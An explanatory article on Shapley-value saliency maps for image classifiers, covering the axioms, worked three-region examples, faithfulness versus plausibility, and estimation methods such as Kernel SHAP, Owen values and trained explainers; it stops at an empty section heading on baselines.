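# Do Shapley-based saliency maps show the regions image classifiers actually use?

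## What does a Shapley-based saliency map claim to show?

A Shapley-based saliency map scores each part of an image by its average effect on an image classifier's output. To make one, a researcher divides the image into regions, hides them in many combinations, and records how the output changes when a given region is revealed. The rule for averaging these changes is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Developers and auditors use these maps to find out whether a classifier that labels a photograph "dog" relies on the animal or on something that often appears with it, such as a lawn.

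### Image classifiers, class scores and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and picks one label from a fixed list of classes. It first computes a number for each class, called a logit, which may be positive or negative. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total to give probabilities between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Logits and probabilities are both class scores, and researchers build saliency maps on either. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses the logit of one chosen class, whereas *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses the probability that the classifier gets the image right.

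A saliency map gives each part of the input image a score for its effect on one of these numbers, and people usually view it as a heat map over the picture. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, name Simonyan and colleagues (2013) among the pioneers of the technique. Those early maps came from the gradient of the class score, which measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly.

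A Shapley-based saliency map describes one classifier, one image and one class. The same patch of water may raise the score for "duck" and lower the score for "dog", so the user has to choose a class before calculating the map, and most choose the predicted one. The map's dependence on the classifier is easier to overlook. Żołna and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies of a smaller image, side by side. One classifier could use only the left half and another only the right half, and both would be equally accurate. Correct maps for these two classifiers would highlight opposite halves, and neither would show all the evidence in the image. Żołna and colleagues count this as a drawback, because they want to find everything that could help a classification, for instance in a medical scan. Someone auditing a particular classifier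 wants the map to depend on it, because the audit concerns the evidence that classifier uses, which can differ from the evidence available in the image.

### The Shapley value

The simplest way to score a region is to hide it, leave everything else in place, and measure how far the class score falls. This method can miss regions that matter, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) show in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with the expression (1 OR 1). Its value is 1, and someone who knows Boolean logic would still answer 1 with either digit covered. Hiding one digit at a time therefore gives both digits a score of zero, although together they are the only reason for the answer. A photograph of a car with two visible headlights could produce the same result if either headlight were enough for the classifier.

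They fix this by considering every subset of the inputs. With both digits covered, the expected answer is 3/4, since three of the four possible pairs give 1. Uncovering either digit raises it to 1, and uncovering the other adds nothing. The Shapley value splits the total gain of 1/4 evenly, so each digit gets 1/8.

For an image, the players of the game are its *n* regions. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists the usual candidates: superpixels (small connected regions of pixels with similar colour and position), square patches, object proposals and the outlines of recognised objects. A coalition is a set of regions that stay visible while the rest are hidden. The value function *v* gives each coalition a number, usually the class score on the partly hidden image. A filler called the baseline replaces the hidden pixels, and the choice of baseline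 matters. By convention the empty coalition has value zero, so researchers subtract the score of the fully hidden image from every score.

When region *i* joins a coalition *S*, the value changes by *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*). This change is the region's marginal contribution to *S*, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of all of them:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

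Here *N* is the set of all regions and |*S*| is the number of regions in *S*. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the weights in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If the regions appear one at a time in random order, the weight of *S* is the probability that exactly the members of *S* appear before region *i*. The formula therefore gives region *i*'s average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

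This average is the only way of scoring regions that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the scores of all regions add up to the difference between the class score of the whole image and that of the fully hidden image. Symmetry means that two regions receive equal scores if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither. The null-player property means that a region receives a score of zero if adding it never changes the value of any coalition. Additivity means that if a classifier's logits are the sum of two other classifiers' logits, each region's score for that classifier is the sum of its scores for the other two.

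Shapley proved that only one rule has all four properties. The proof, as Sarpong and Commey outline it, also shows how the rule works. It begins with a simple game in which a particular group of regions earns one point if all its members are visible and nothing otherwise. Regions outside the group are null players and get zero, and by symmetry and efficiency, its members split the point equally. Every game is a weighted sum of such simple games, so additivity determines each region's share in any game. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reach the same formula by breaking the classifier's output into interactions, one for each group of features, and dividing each interaction equally among the features in that group.

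The Shapley value comes from game theory. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players, and mentions its use in economic and political models. Statisticians later applied it to regression, to divide the explained variance among predictors. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain individual predictions of any type of classifier. This use became popular through SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing methods all approximate a prediction by a constant plus one term for each feature that is present. They then proved that, within this family, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The terms must add up to the prediction, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must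 not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context.

### An example with three regions

Consider a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and divide it into the head (H), the body (T, for torso) and the grass (G). Let *v* be the logit for "dog", measured from its level when all three regions are hidden. Suppose the classifier produces these values:

| Visible regions | none | H | T | G | H, T | H, G | T, G | H, T, G |
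|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Three regions can appear in six orders. In the order head, body, grass, the head lifts the score from 0 to 4, the body from 4 to 7, and the grass leaves it at 7. The other orders work the same way:

| Order of appearance | Head adds | Body adds | Grass adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, T, G | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| H, G, T | 4 | 2 | 1 |
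| T, H, G | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| T, G, H | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| G, H, T | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| G, T, H | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3.67 | 2.17 | 1.17 |

The averages are the Shapley values. Before rounding they are 22/6, 13/6 and 7/6, and they sum to 7, as efficiency requires.

The grass receives a sixth of the total credit, even though hiding only the grass leaves the score at 7. Its credit comes entirely from images in which the head, the body or both are hidden. Adding the grass raises the score by 2 when both are hidden, by 2 when only the body is visible, and by 1 when only the head is visible.

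Breaking the score into interactions gives the same result. On their own, the head, body and grass are worth 4, 2 and 2. Head and body together are worth 1 more than the sum of their separate values, head and grass are worth 1 less, and body and grass are worth exactly the sum. The three-way interaction is −1. Shapley values split each interaction equally among its regions, so the value for the grass is its own 2, minus 1/2 for its interaction with the head and 1/3 for the three-way interaction, or about 1.17.

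This credit is arithmetically correct and may even be useful. The grass could be a back-up cue for when the dog stands half behind a tree, just as either digit of (1 OR 1) backs up the other. Hiding the regions one at a time would have given 3, 2 and 0, which misses the back-up cue and adds up to 5 instead of 7. But it is a misreading of the map to take 1.17 as the amount by which the score would drop without the grass. Nagarajan and colleagues study a more serious version of the problem, where a region lowers the score of the complete image but may still have a positive average.

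Real cases have the same structure but many more regions. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* uses an algorithm to divide one image into 247 superpixels and fills hidden superpixels with the average of 50 images chosen at random from the dataset. This gives about 10<sup>74</sup> coalitions, which is too many to list, so the Shapley values are estimated from 50,000 samples.

### Correct, faithful and plausible

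Someone who sees 1.17 on the grass might ask three different questions. Is this the correct Shapley value of the game in the table? Does the game capture the classifier's dependence on the grass? Does a map that gives the grass some credit look sensible to people? Writers on saliency maps often fail to separate these questions, but a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Whether a region's Shapley value is correct is a matter of computation. Anyone can check the three-region example by hand. For 247 superpixels the values are estimated, but each region still has a definite exact value, and the error is the estimate's distance from it.

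Whether the game captures the classifier's dependence is a question of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language processing in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. For saliency maps, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) more concretely requires the map to identify all image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, so conclusions vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, because an explanation is an approximation and always loses something. They would rather ask how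 faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs.

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and a plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. From cases like this they conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

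For the dog photograph, most viewers would probably prefer a map that assigns zero to the grass over the one that assigns it 1.17. But if the classifier does respond to lawns, an auditor using the map with zero would miss the kind of reliance they are looking for.

The literature on Shapley values has not always separated plausibility from faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee present agreement with human intuition, as measured in user studies, as an advantage of their estimation methods, and Jacovi and Goldberg list that paper among works that conflate the two. The criticism seems fair for image maps, because a user study can show that people find a certain way of sharing credit natural, but not which pixels a network depends on.

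### Why the axioms do not make a map faithful

Defenders of Shapley values often cite the uniqueness theorem, which rules out arbitrary ways of dividing the credit. It also guarantees that a region that never affects the classifier's score gets a Shapley value of exactly zero. But a region with a value of zero may still affect the score, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

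The theorem gives a way to divide *v* among the players once someone has chosen the game, meaning both *v* and the players, but it does not determine how to choose them. Sarpong and Commey conclude from this that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they think the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based work.

In the dog example, the seemingly technical choice of *v* can change the Shapley values considerably. Suppose the classifier has only two classes, dog and cat, that both logits are 0 when everything is hidden, and that the cat logit stays at 0 whichever regions are shown. If *v* is the probability of "dog" instead of its logit, it starts at 0.5, reaches 0.88 with the grass alone and 0.98 with the head alone, and ends at 0.999 for the whole image. The Shapley values become 0.205 for the head, 0.149 for the body and 0.146 for the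 grass. The grass's share of the credit rises from 17% to 29%, almost as much as the body's. The classifier and the photograph haven't changed, and both sets of values satisfy all four axioms.

The scores also depend on the choice of players. If the head and the body form a single region, that region gets 6 and the grass gets 1. When they were separate, they got 5.83 together and the grass got 1.17. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, prove a related point for data in which one feature is an exact copy of another. If the value function averages the model's output over everything compatible with the visible features, counting the copy as a separate player changes the scores of all the features, even though the model's output is the same on every real data point.

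Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom. Without it, other rules become possible, including one that gives null players zero and divides the total equally among the other players. That rule would assign 2.33 each to the head, the body and the grass. Nobody would want that map, and only additivity rules it out. But the justification for the axiom is thin. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient", and they doubt that the sum of two games means much. For classifiers the sum can mean something, since engineers do add up the scores of several networks. This makes the axiom convenient, but it is hardly a reason to think that the axiom leads to the evidence a single network uses.

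However, Shapley values reduce the example's seven coalition values to three numbers, so very different games can have identical ones. A second classifier's "dog" logit could be a simple sum: 3.67 if the head is visible, plus 2.17 for the body, plus 1.17 for the grass. Its map would be identical to the one in the example. But removing the grass from the full photograph would lower this classifier's logit by 1.17 and leave the first classifier's unchanged.

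Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, prove a theorem about how this loss of information affects rankings. They call an order of players best if it gives the highest total when the coalition's values are added up as each player joins. They show that any game with at least three players can be altered so that every Shapley value stays the same but the best order moves from one group of orders to another. They trace the weakness to linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. In one of their four-player examples, the Shapley ranking is the best order for each of two games but the worst for their sum. They found this example almost instantly by random search, so such cases cannot be very rare, although its numbers do not come from an image classifier.

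Further counterexamples use exact Shapley values, so estimation error cannot explain them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions in which a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction has a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has zero. The null-player property does not prevent this, because it guarantees zero credit only to features that change no coalition's value. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that some of the axioms suit image data badly and need reformulating. Constructed counterexamples show that the axioms do not guarantee faithfulness, but only experiments can determine how often the maps of real classifiers mislead.

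The axioms have even less bearing on plausibility, since none of them concerns what people expect to see. Kumar and colleagues draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, and they pick out a few causes that make the difference. A Shapley value averages over every possible contrast, including many that no one would think of, such as a lawn with a dog's body but no head. Efficiency then requires the scores to add up to the total, so the grass gets credit that a person asked about the complete photograph might not give it.

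People still trust the numbers. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey of data scientists in which many misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but used it anyway to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. They also describe a company meeting where managers declared a model useful based only on its feature-importance list, because some of the highly weighted features matched their business intuition.

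## How is a Shapley value computed for each region?

Computing the exact Shapley values for the three regions of the dog photograph takes eight runs of the classifier. Most maps have dozens or hundreds of regions, so researchers either estimate the values from a sample of coalitions or compute a related quantity, the Owen value, which requires fewer coalitions.

### From photograph to map

Suppose the photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers. The calculation has six steps:

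1. Divide the image into regions. A 7 by 7 grid, for example, gives 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Choose the class score, here the logit for "dog".
3. Pick a coalition of regions to keep, and replace all the others with the baseline, for instance a uniform grey.
4. Run the classifier on this partly hidden image and record the class score, minus the score of the fully hidden image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other coalitions, and average the marginal contributions of each region.
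6. Colour each region according to its average, often red for positive and blue for negative values, and lay the result over the photograph.

The program needs only the classifier's outputs, so the procedure works for any type of classifier. Vision transformers allow a different version of step 3. These networks cut the image into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and combine information from them through a mechanism called attention. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) hide a patch by masking its attention values, so that the network ignores it. This method needs no filler, but it requires access to the network's internals.

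### Sampling random orders

The exact calculation requires the class score for every coalition, and *n* regions form 2<sup>*n*</sup> coalitions. A 7 by 7 grid has about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> coalitions, and an 8 by 8 grid has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. At a thousand images per second, scoring them all would take about 18,000 years for the smaller grid and 585 million years for the larger one.

Permutation sampling avoids this by using the fact that a Shapley value is an average over orders. The program draws *m* orders at random instead of going through all of them. For each order, it starts from the fully hidden image, reveals the regions one by one, and notes how much each adds to the score. The estimate for region *i* is

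$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl[v\bigl(P_i^{(k)}\cup\{i\}\bigr)-v\bigl(P_i^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $P_i^{(k)}$ is the set of regions that come before *i* in the *k*-th order. All orders share the fully hidden image and the complete one, so each order adds *n* − 1 runs, and *m* orders take *m*(*n* − 1) + 2 runs.

The estimate is correct on average, and its standard error is σ/√*m*, where σ is the standard deviation of the region's marginal contribution across orders. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. In the dog photograph, the grass adds 0, 1, 0, 2, 2 and 2 in the six possible orders, so σ is 0.90. A region with the same σ in a larger grid would have these errors:

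| Random orders | Standard error | Runs for 7 by 7 | Runs for 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 482 | 632 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 4,802 | 6,302 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 48,002 | 63,002 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 480,002 | 630,002 |

An error of 0.09 matters more when the scores are small. It hardly affects a comparison between the head (3.67) and the grass (1.17). But if a total of 7 logits is divided among 49 squares, the average score is only 0.14. Small squares usually have a smaller σ than a whole lawn, but with 100 orders, the ranking of squares with middling scores may still be largely random.

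Checking the total does not reveal this, because the contributions in any single order add up to the score of the complete image. The estimates therefore add up to it too, even with *m* = 1, so a program can satisfy the efficiency axiom exactly while getting every individual score wrong.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* that sampling can have high variance when the number of runs per image is limited. Their L-Shapley method considers only coalitions of a region and its neighbours on the grid, and keeps all other regions hidden. With the four nearest neighbours, each region needs 32 coalition values, however large the grid is. C-Shapley also drops coalitions whose members do not form a connected patch. Chen and colleagues prove that the error of L-Shapley is small if a region is nearly independent of distant regions once its neighbours are known.

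Photographs often break this condition. In the example of the car with two headlights, either headlight is enough for the classifier. If the headlights are far apart, L-Shapley never shows both together, so each gets full credit instead of the half that the Shapley value would give it.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, which obtains all the values at once from a weighted linear regression. The regression approximates the score of each coalition by adding up one number for each visible region. If a coalition with *s* of the *n* regions visible has the weight

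$$w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

then the numbers with the smallest weighted squared error are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the fully hidden and the complete image, which forces the regression to match those two scores exactly.

In the dog photograph, the six other coalitions all have a weight of 1/3. The head's number should be close to 4, its score alone, but also close to 3, because the three numbers must sum to 7 and the body and grass together score 4. Since the weights are equal, the best compromise is 3.5. The same calculation gives 2 for the body and 1 for the grass. The three numbers add up to 6.5, so the regression raises each by 1/6 to reach 7. The results are 3.67, 2.17 and 1.17, the same as the averages over the six orders.

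With more regions, the program fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. The formula gives the most weight to images that are almost empty or almost complete. In a 7 by 7 grid, the 49 coalitions with a single visible square have a combined weight of 1, while the 63 trillion coalitions with 24 visible squares have a combined weight of 0.08. If a program samples in proportion to these weights, about half of its images have at most four squares visible or at most four hidden. LIME, an older method, fits a similar regression, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, so its scores are generally not Shapley values.

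Kernel SHAP uses each run of the classifier to help estimate the scores of all regions, and Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy. But Covert and colleagues found that it took more than 100,000 samples to converge for vision transformers.

By contrast, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) use only 1,024 coalitions in *MorphoSHAP*. Their regions are not transformer patches, which may explain part of the difference. When they varied the number of coalitions from 32 to 4,096, the results of their insertion and deletion tests did not change beyond 256. But these tests depend only on how a map ranks the regions, so stable results do not show that the values themselves have converged.

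### Trained explainers

To explain thousands of images without starting from scratch each time, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a second neural network, the explainer, to estimate Shapley values in a single pass. The training doesn't require correct Shapley values. The explainer outputs a score for each region, regions are hidden at random, and training reduces the squared difference between the classifier's score for the partly hidden image and the sum of the visible regions' scores. This is the same regression as in Kernel SHAP, with the same weights, but fitted across a whole collection of images.

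Covert and colleagues adapt this to vision transformers in a method called ViT Shapley. They train an existing vision transformer further to serve as the explainer. It scores all 196 patches for all classes in one pass, and a final adjustment makes the scores add up to the correct total. They prove that the estimation error, averaged over images, goes to zero as the training loss approaches its minimum, but the map for an unusual photograph may still be far off.

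ViT Shapley may also explain a slightly different classifier from the one in use. Many transformers were never trained on images with missing patches. For these, Covert and colleagues train a copy to reproduce the original's predictions from partial images, then compute the Shapley values of the copy.

The savings come only after training the explainers, which itself takes a lot of computation. In *Salvage*, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) trained their explainers for about 18,000 rounds, each with 64 images and 32 random masks per image. That makes about 37 million partly hidden images, as many as Kernel SHAP would use for 370 maps at 100,000 runs each.

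Naouar and colleagues also argue that ViT Shapley's squared error is poorly suited to probabilities, and that its random masks too often produce images to which the classifier assigns a class probability near 0 or 1. Their explainer learns two numbers for each patch, one for when it is visible and one for when it is hidden, and the patch's score is the difference. They convert the sum of these numbers into probabilities, compare those with the classifier's, and choose masks that target the patches with the highest and lowest current scores. But the numbers are added before the conversion, so the scores are closer to a division of the logit than of the probability.

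### How the division changes the ranking

All these estimators take the regions as given. In the dog photograph, a different division can even reverse the ranking.

Suppose a grid cuts the head into quarters, and the classifier recognises the head only if all four are visible. Alternatively, suppose the head stays whole but the body and the grass have similar colours and end up in one region. The classifier and the photograph are the same in all three rows:

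| Division | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 3.67 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| Head cut into quarters | 0.83 for each quarter | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Body and grass merged | 3.50 | 3.50 for both together | 3.50 for both together |

The head ranks first as a single region, but when it is cut into quarters, each quarter ranks last, below the grass, because it adds nothing until the other three are visible. Cutting the head also raises the grass's value. The grass adds more when it appears before the head is complete, which now happens in four fifths of the orders instead of half. If the head and grass are merged into one region, the map shows both in the same colour.

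The effect of a cut depends on the classifier. If the classifier could recognise the head from any one quarter, each quarter would get 0.98 and the grass only 0.73. Users of a map rarely know which of these cases applies.

The map also depends on how the program colours the regions. It can give every pixel the full score of its region, or divide the score by the region's area. If each quarter of the head covers 2.5% of the image and the grass covers 60%, dividing by area gives each quarter 0.33 per percent of the image and the grass 0.03. The head then ranks above the grass again, although the Shapley values are the same.

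### Grids, superpixels and segmentation masks

A fixed grid is the easiest way to divide an image. It matches the way vision transformers process images, and it gives every photograph the same number of regions of the same size. But its lines cut through objects, as they do through the dog's head, and squares on the dog's edge contain both dog and lawn.

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) groups pixels by colour and position into regions called superpixels. It uses *k*-means, an algorithm that assigns each pixel to the nearest of several cluster centres and then moves the centres. A setting called compactness determines how much position counts compared with colour. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* uses SLIC to divide a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions. Seven of the ten regions with the highest Shapley values lie on the bear's shoulders, so someone who looked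 only at the top ten would learn little about the rest of the bear.

SLIC follows colour edges better than a grid does, but *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* argues that SLIC can split a single object or join unrelated things that look alike.

Segmentation models try to outline whole objects and their parts. A method called Explain Any Concept uses the masks from one such model, SAM (Segment Anything Model), as the players. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this. SAM's masks can overlap, so a pixel may belong to several players. The masks are also fixed before the calculation begins, so if SAM misses a small detail that the classifier uses, the Shapley calculation can't separate that detail from its surroundings. This second problem also affects grids and superpixels, and it is the main reason for using a hierarchy,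 in which a program can subdivide a region that turns out to matter.

### The Owen value

A hierarchy groups small regions into larger ones, and these into still larger ones, up to the whole image. Methods that use a hierarchy usually compute the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 for players who belong to teams. Like the Shapley value, it is an average over orders, but only over orders in which the members of each team appear consecutively. When a region is added, every team other than its own is therefore either completely visible or completely hidden.

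Suppose the head and the body form a team. Two of the six orders then drop out, because the grass appears between the head and the body. In the remaining four, the head adds 4, 5, 3 and 3, so its Owen value is 3.75. Other teams give other values:

| Team | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 3.67 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| Head and body | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Body and grass | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
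| Head and grass | 3.75 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The totals are always 7, so efficiency still holds. The differences are small here, but they come entirely from the grouping.

The Owen value can also partly correct the distortion caused by cutting up an object. If the four quarters of the head form a team, they get 3.67 together, the same as the whole head got, and the body and the grass return to 2.17 and 1.17. Each quarter still gets only 0.92, less than the grass, unless the program divides the scores by area.

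Unlike the Shapley value, the Owen value can assign different values to identical regions in different teams. Suppose a photograph contains three identical cues, and the score rises by 1 if at least one is present. The Shapley value gives each cue 1/3. If two of them form a team, the Owen value gives those two 1/4 each and the third 1/2. The third cue would look twice as important on the map only because it is in another branch of the hierarchy.

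O-Shap presents this as an advantage. It replaces the symmetry axiom with group symmetry, which requires equal scores only for interchangeable pixels in the same group, because a pixel's position matters to a network. It also replaces the null-player property with a group version, which gives every pixel in a group a score of zero if the group as a whole never changes the classifier's output. O-Shap argues that a single pixel may seem useless because its neighbours carry the same information, even though the group as a whole matters.

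That argument is weaker than it looks, because the original null-player property does not apply to a pixel whose neighbours can replace it. Such a pixel still changes the score when those neighbours are hidden. A true null player's marginal contributions are all zero, so the Owen value also gives it zero.

The practical attraction of the Owen value is its cost. Rashid and colleagues derive a formula for hierarchies in which every region splits into two. Let *T* be the region to be divided, *Q* the part of the image that is already visible, and *i* a pixel in *T*<sub>1</sub>, one of the two halves of *T*. Then

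$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)&\text{if }T\text{ splits into }T_1\text{ and }T_2\\[4pt]\dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|}&\text{if }T\text{ does not split}\end{cases}$$

The calculation starts with the whole image as *T* and nothing visible. At each split, the program evaluates each half twice, once with the other half hidden and once with it visible, and averages the results. When it reaches a region it won't split further, it measures the region's marginal contribution and divides it evenly among the region's |*T*| pixels.

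Besides the runs on the fully hidden and the complete image, one level of splitting takes 2 runs, two levels take 10, and three levels take 42. An 8 by 8 grid needs six levels, so computing the exact Owen values of its 64 squares takes 2,732 runs, including those two. That is less than half of what 100 random orders would take. But Owen values are defined differently from Shapley values, so more computing would not turn one into the other. Rashid and colleagues, for example, call their Owen values simply Shapley values, so readers need to check which kind a paper reports.

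### Building a hierarchy

The SHAP software library uses the simplest hierarchy. It cuts a rectangle in half across its longer side, then cuts each half the same way, and so on, down to single pixels if necessary. Researchers call this hierarchy axis-aligned because all cuts are horizontal or vertical.

Splitting everything down to the pixels would take far too many runs, so the program sets a limit. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, each step splits the region with the largest total score and uses two more runs, until the limit is reached. The map has fine detail where the scores are high and large uniform blocks elsewhere. If a block contains equally strong evidence for and against the class, its total is near zero, so the program may never split it and can miss that evidence.

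Axis-aligned cuts also ignore the content of the image. To isolate a dog in the middle of a lawn, the program has to cut many times, and the cost grows about fourfold with each level. ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, keeps the budget and the Owen value but replaces the rectangles with a binary partition tree. The tree grows from the bottom up. At first every pixel is its own region, and the program repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

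$$\text{colour range}^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

All three quantities describe the region the merger would create, and the squared colour range is summed over the red, green and blue channels. Regions of uniform colour therefore merge early, the area term keeps the two parts of each split from being too unequal, and the perimeter term favours compact shapes. As a result, the first splits from the top tend to follow the outlines of objects, so the program can reach the dog in a few splits.

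Rashid and colleagues justify the merging rule by assuming that parts of an image with similar colour and coherent shape are likely to have similar Shapley values. This is plausible for a dark dog on a green lawn but less so for a white dog in snow, where the tree may join an ear to the background. The program can separate them with further splits, but only if enough of the budget remains. The tree depends only on the image, so it will be the same for two classifiers that use different evidence.

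O-Shap makes the hierarchy depend on the classifier. It starts with Canny edge detection, which finds sharp changes in brightness, and treats each area enclosed by edges as a segment. It then runs the classifier on one segment at a time, with everything else replaced by an average value, and merges neighbouring segments with similar class scores until the whole image is one segment. For 50 features in a hierarchy of 2 by 5 by 5, O-Shap reports 4,096 evaluations. Directly counting the coalitions that such a hierarchy allows gives 9,724, but both numbers are far fewer than the 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) coalitions possible without a hierarchy.

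The merging is meant to ensure that if the classifier recognises a dog in a small segment, it also recognises one in every larger segment that contains it. Axis-aligned rectangles cannot guarantee this, because a larger rectangle may add background that lowers the score. O-Shap's proof that its own hierarchy has this property assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores. Real classifiers need not meet that assumption. In the dog example, the head scores 4 and the body 2, but together they score 7 rather than the average of 3. It is therefore reasonable to hope that O-Shap's segments have the property, but confirming it for a given image requires a check with the classifier.

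### Nested shapes as players

MorphoSHAP also uses a hierarchy, but it computes Shapley values instead of Owen values and treats shapes of different sizes as players in the same game. To find the shapes in a greyscale image, it separates the darker pixels from the lighter ones at each brightness level. Every connected patch of dark or light pixels becomes a shape once its holes are filled. Any two shapes are either separate or one is inside the other, and together they form a tree of shapes.

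There are usually too many shapes to score, so Prabhakaran and colleagues sort them by area and discard any that overlaps the already selected shapes by more than 50%. Kernel SHAP then estimates the value of each remaining shape. A pixel stays visible if at least one shape in the coalition contains it. A pixel's score on the finished map is the sum of the values of all the selected shapes that contain it.

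This rule affects the scores of inner shapes. Suppose an image has only two shapes, the outline of a whole dog and the head inside it. The head alone scores 4 and the outline scores 7. If the head appears first, it adds 4 and the outline adds 3. If the outline appears first, it adds 7 and the head adds nothing, because it is already visible. Averaging over the two orders gives the head a value of 2 and the outline a value of 5. On the map, the head's pixels get 7 because they lie in both shapes, and the rest of the dog gets 5, even though the body may contribute little on its own. High scores on a MorphoSHAP map can therefore come from a larger shape that surrounds the pixels.

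Each shape also gets a label for its size and geometry, such as "small circle" or "large elongated structure", which lets users compare explanations across images. The labels don't affect the Shapley values. The parts of the image outside all selected shapes stay visible in every coalition and never receive a score, so a classifier could depend on them without any sign of it on the map. This is a serious limit for anyone looking for background cues. Prabhakaran and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when a classifier relies mainly on fine textures.

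### Pixel gradients and network activations

Several methods with "Shapley" or "SHAP" in their names do not hide regions of the image. Gradient SHAP, for example, scores individual pixels. It picks a random point on the path from a baseline image to the photograph, calculates how fast the class score changes there as each pixel changes, and multiplies this rate by the difference between the pixel's values in the photograph and the baseline. It then averages the results over many points. At each point, every pixel is a blend of its two values, whereas a region-level method shows each region either fully or not at all. Rashid and colleagues therefore group Gradient SHAP with gradient methods in their comparison. Gradient SHAP's results are evidence about the score's sensitivity along these blends and may not apply to maps made by hiding whole regions.

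*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) computes Shapley values by permutation sampling, but its players are inside the network. In a convolutional network, the type of classifier the method was designed for, the last convolutional layer outputs a coarse grid of numbers called activations. Each position in this grid is a player. The method removes a position by replacing its activations with the average over the whole grid, then measures the change in the probability of the class. Finally, it enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph.

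The result looks like a map of the image divided into a 7 by 7 grid, which is the exact size of the activation grid in some networks. Each position in the activation grid combines information from a wide area of the image, so a high score above the dog's head can partly reflect the lawn around it. Scoring a position is therefore different from testing what happens when the corresponding square of the photograph is hidden.

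ShapleyCAM differs more from the region-level procedure. Prabhakaran and colleagues group it with methods that build a heat map from gradients and activations, such as the widely used Grad-CAM. For the two convolutional networks they tested, ShapleyCAM's average insertion and deletion scores matched Grad-CAM's to three decimal places on all five datasets.

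## How much does the map depend on what replaces a hidden region?

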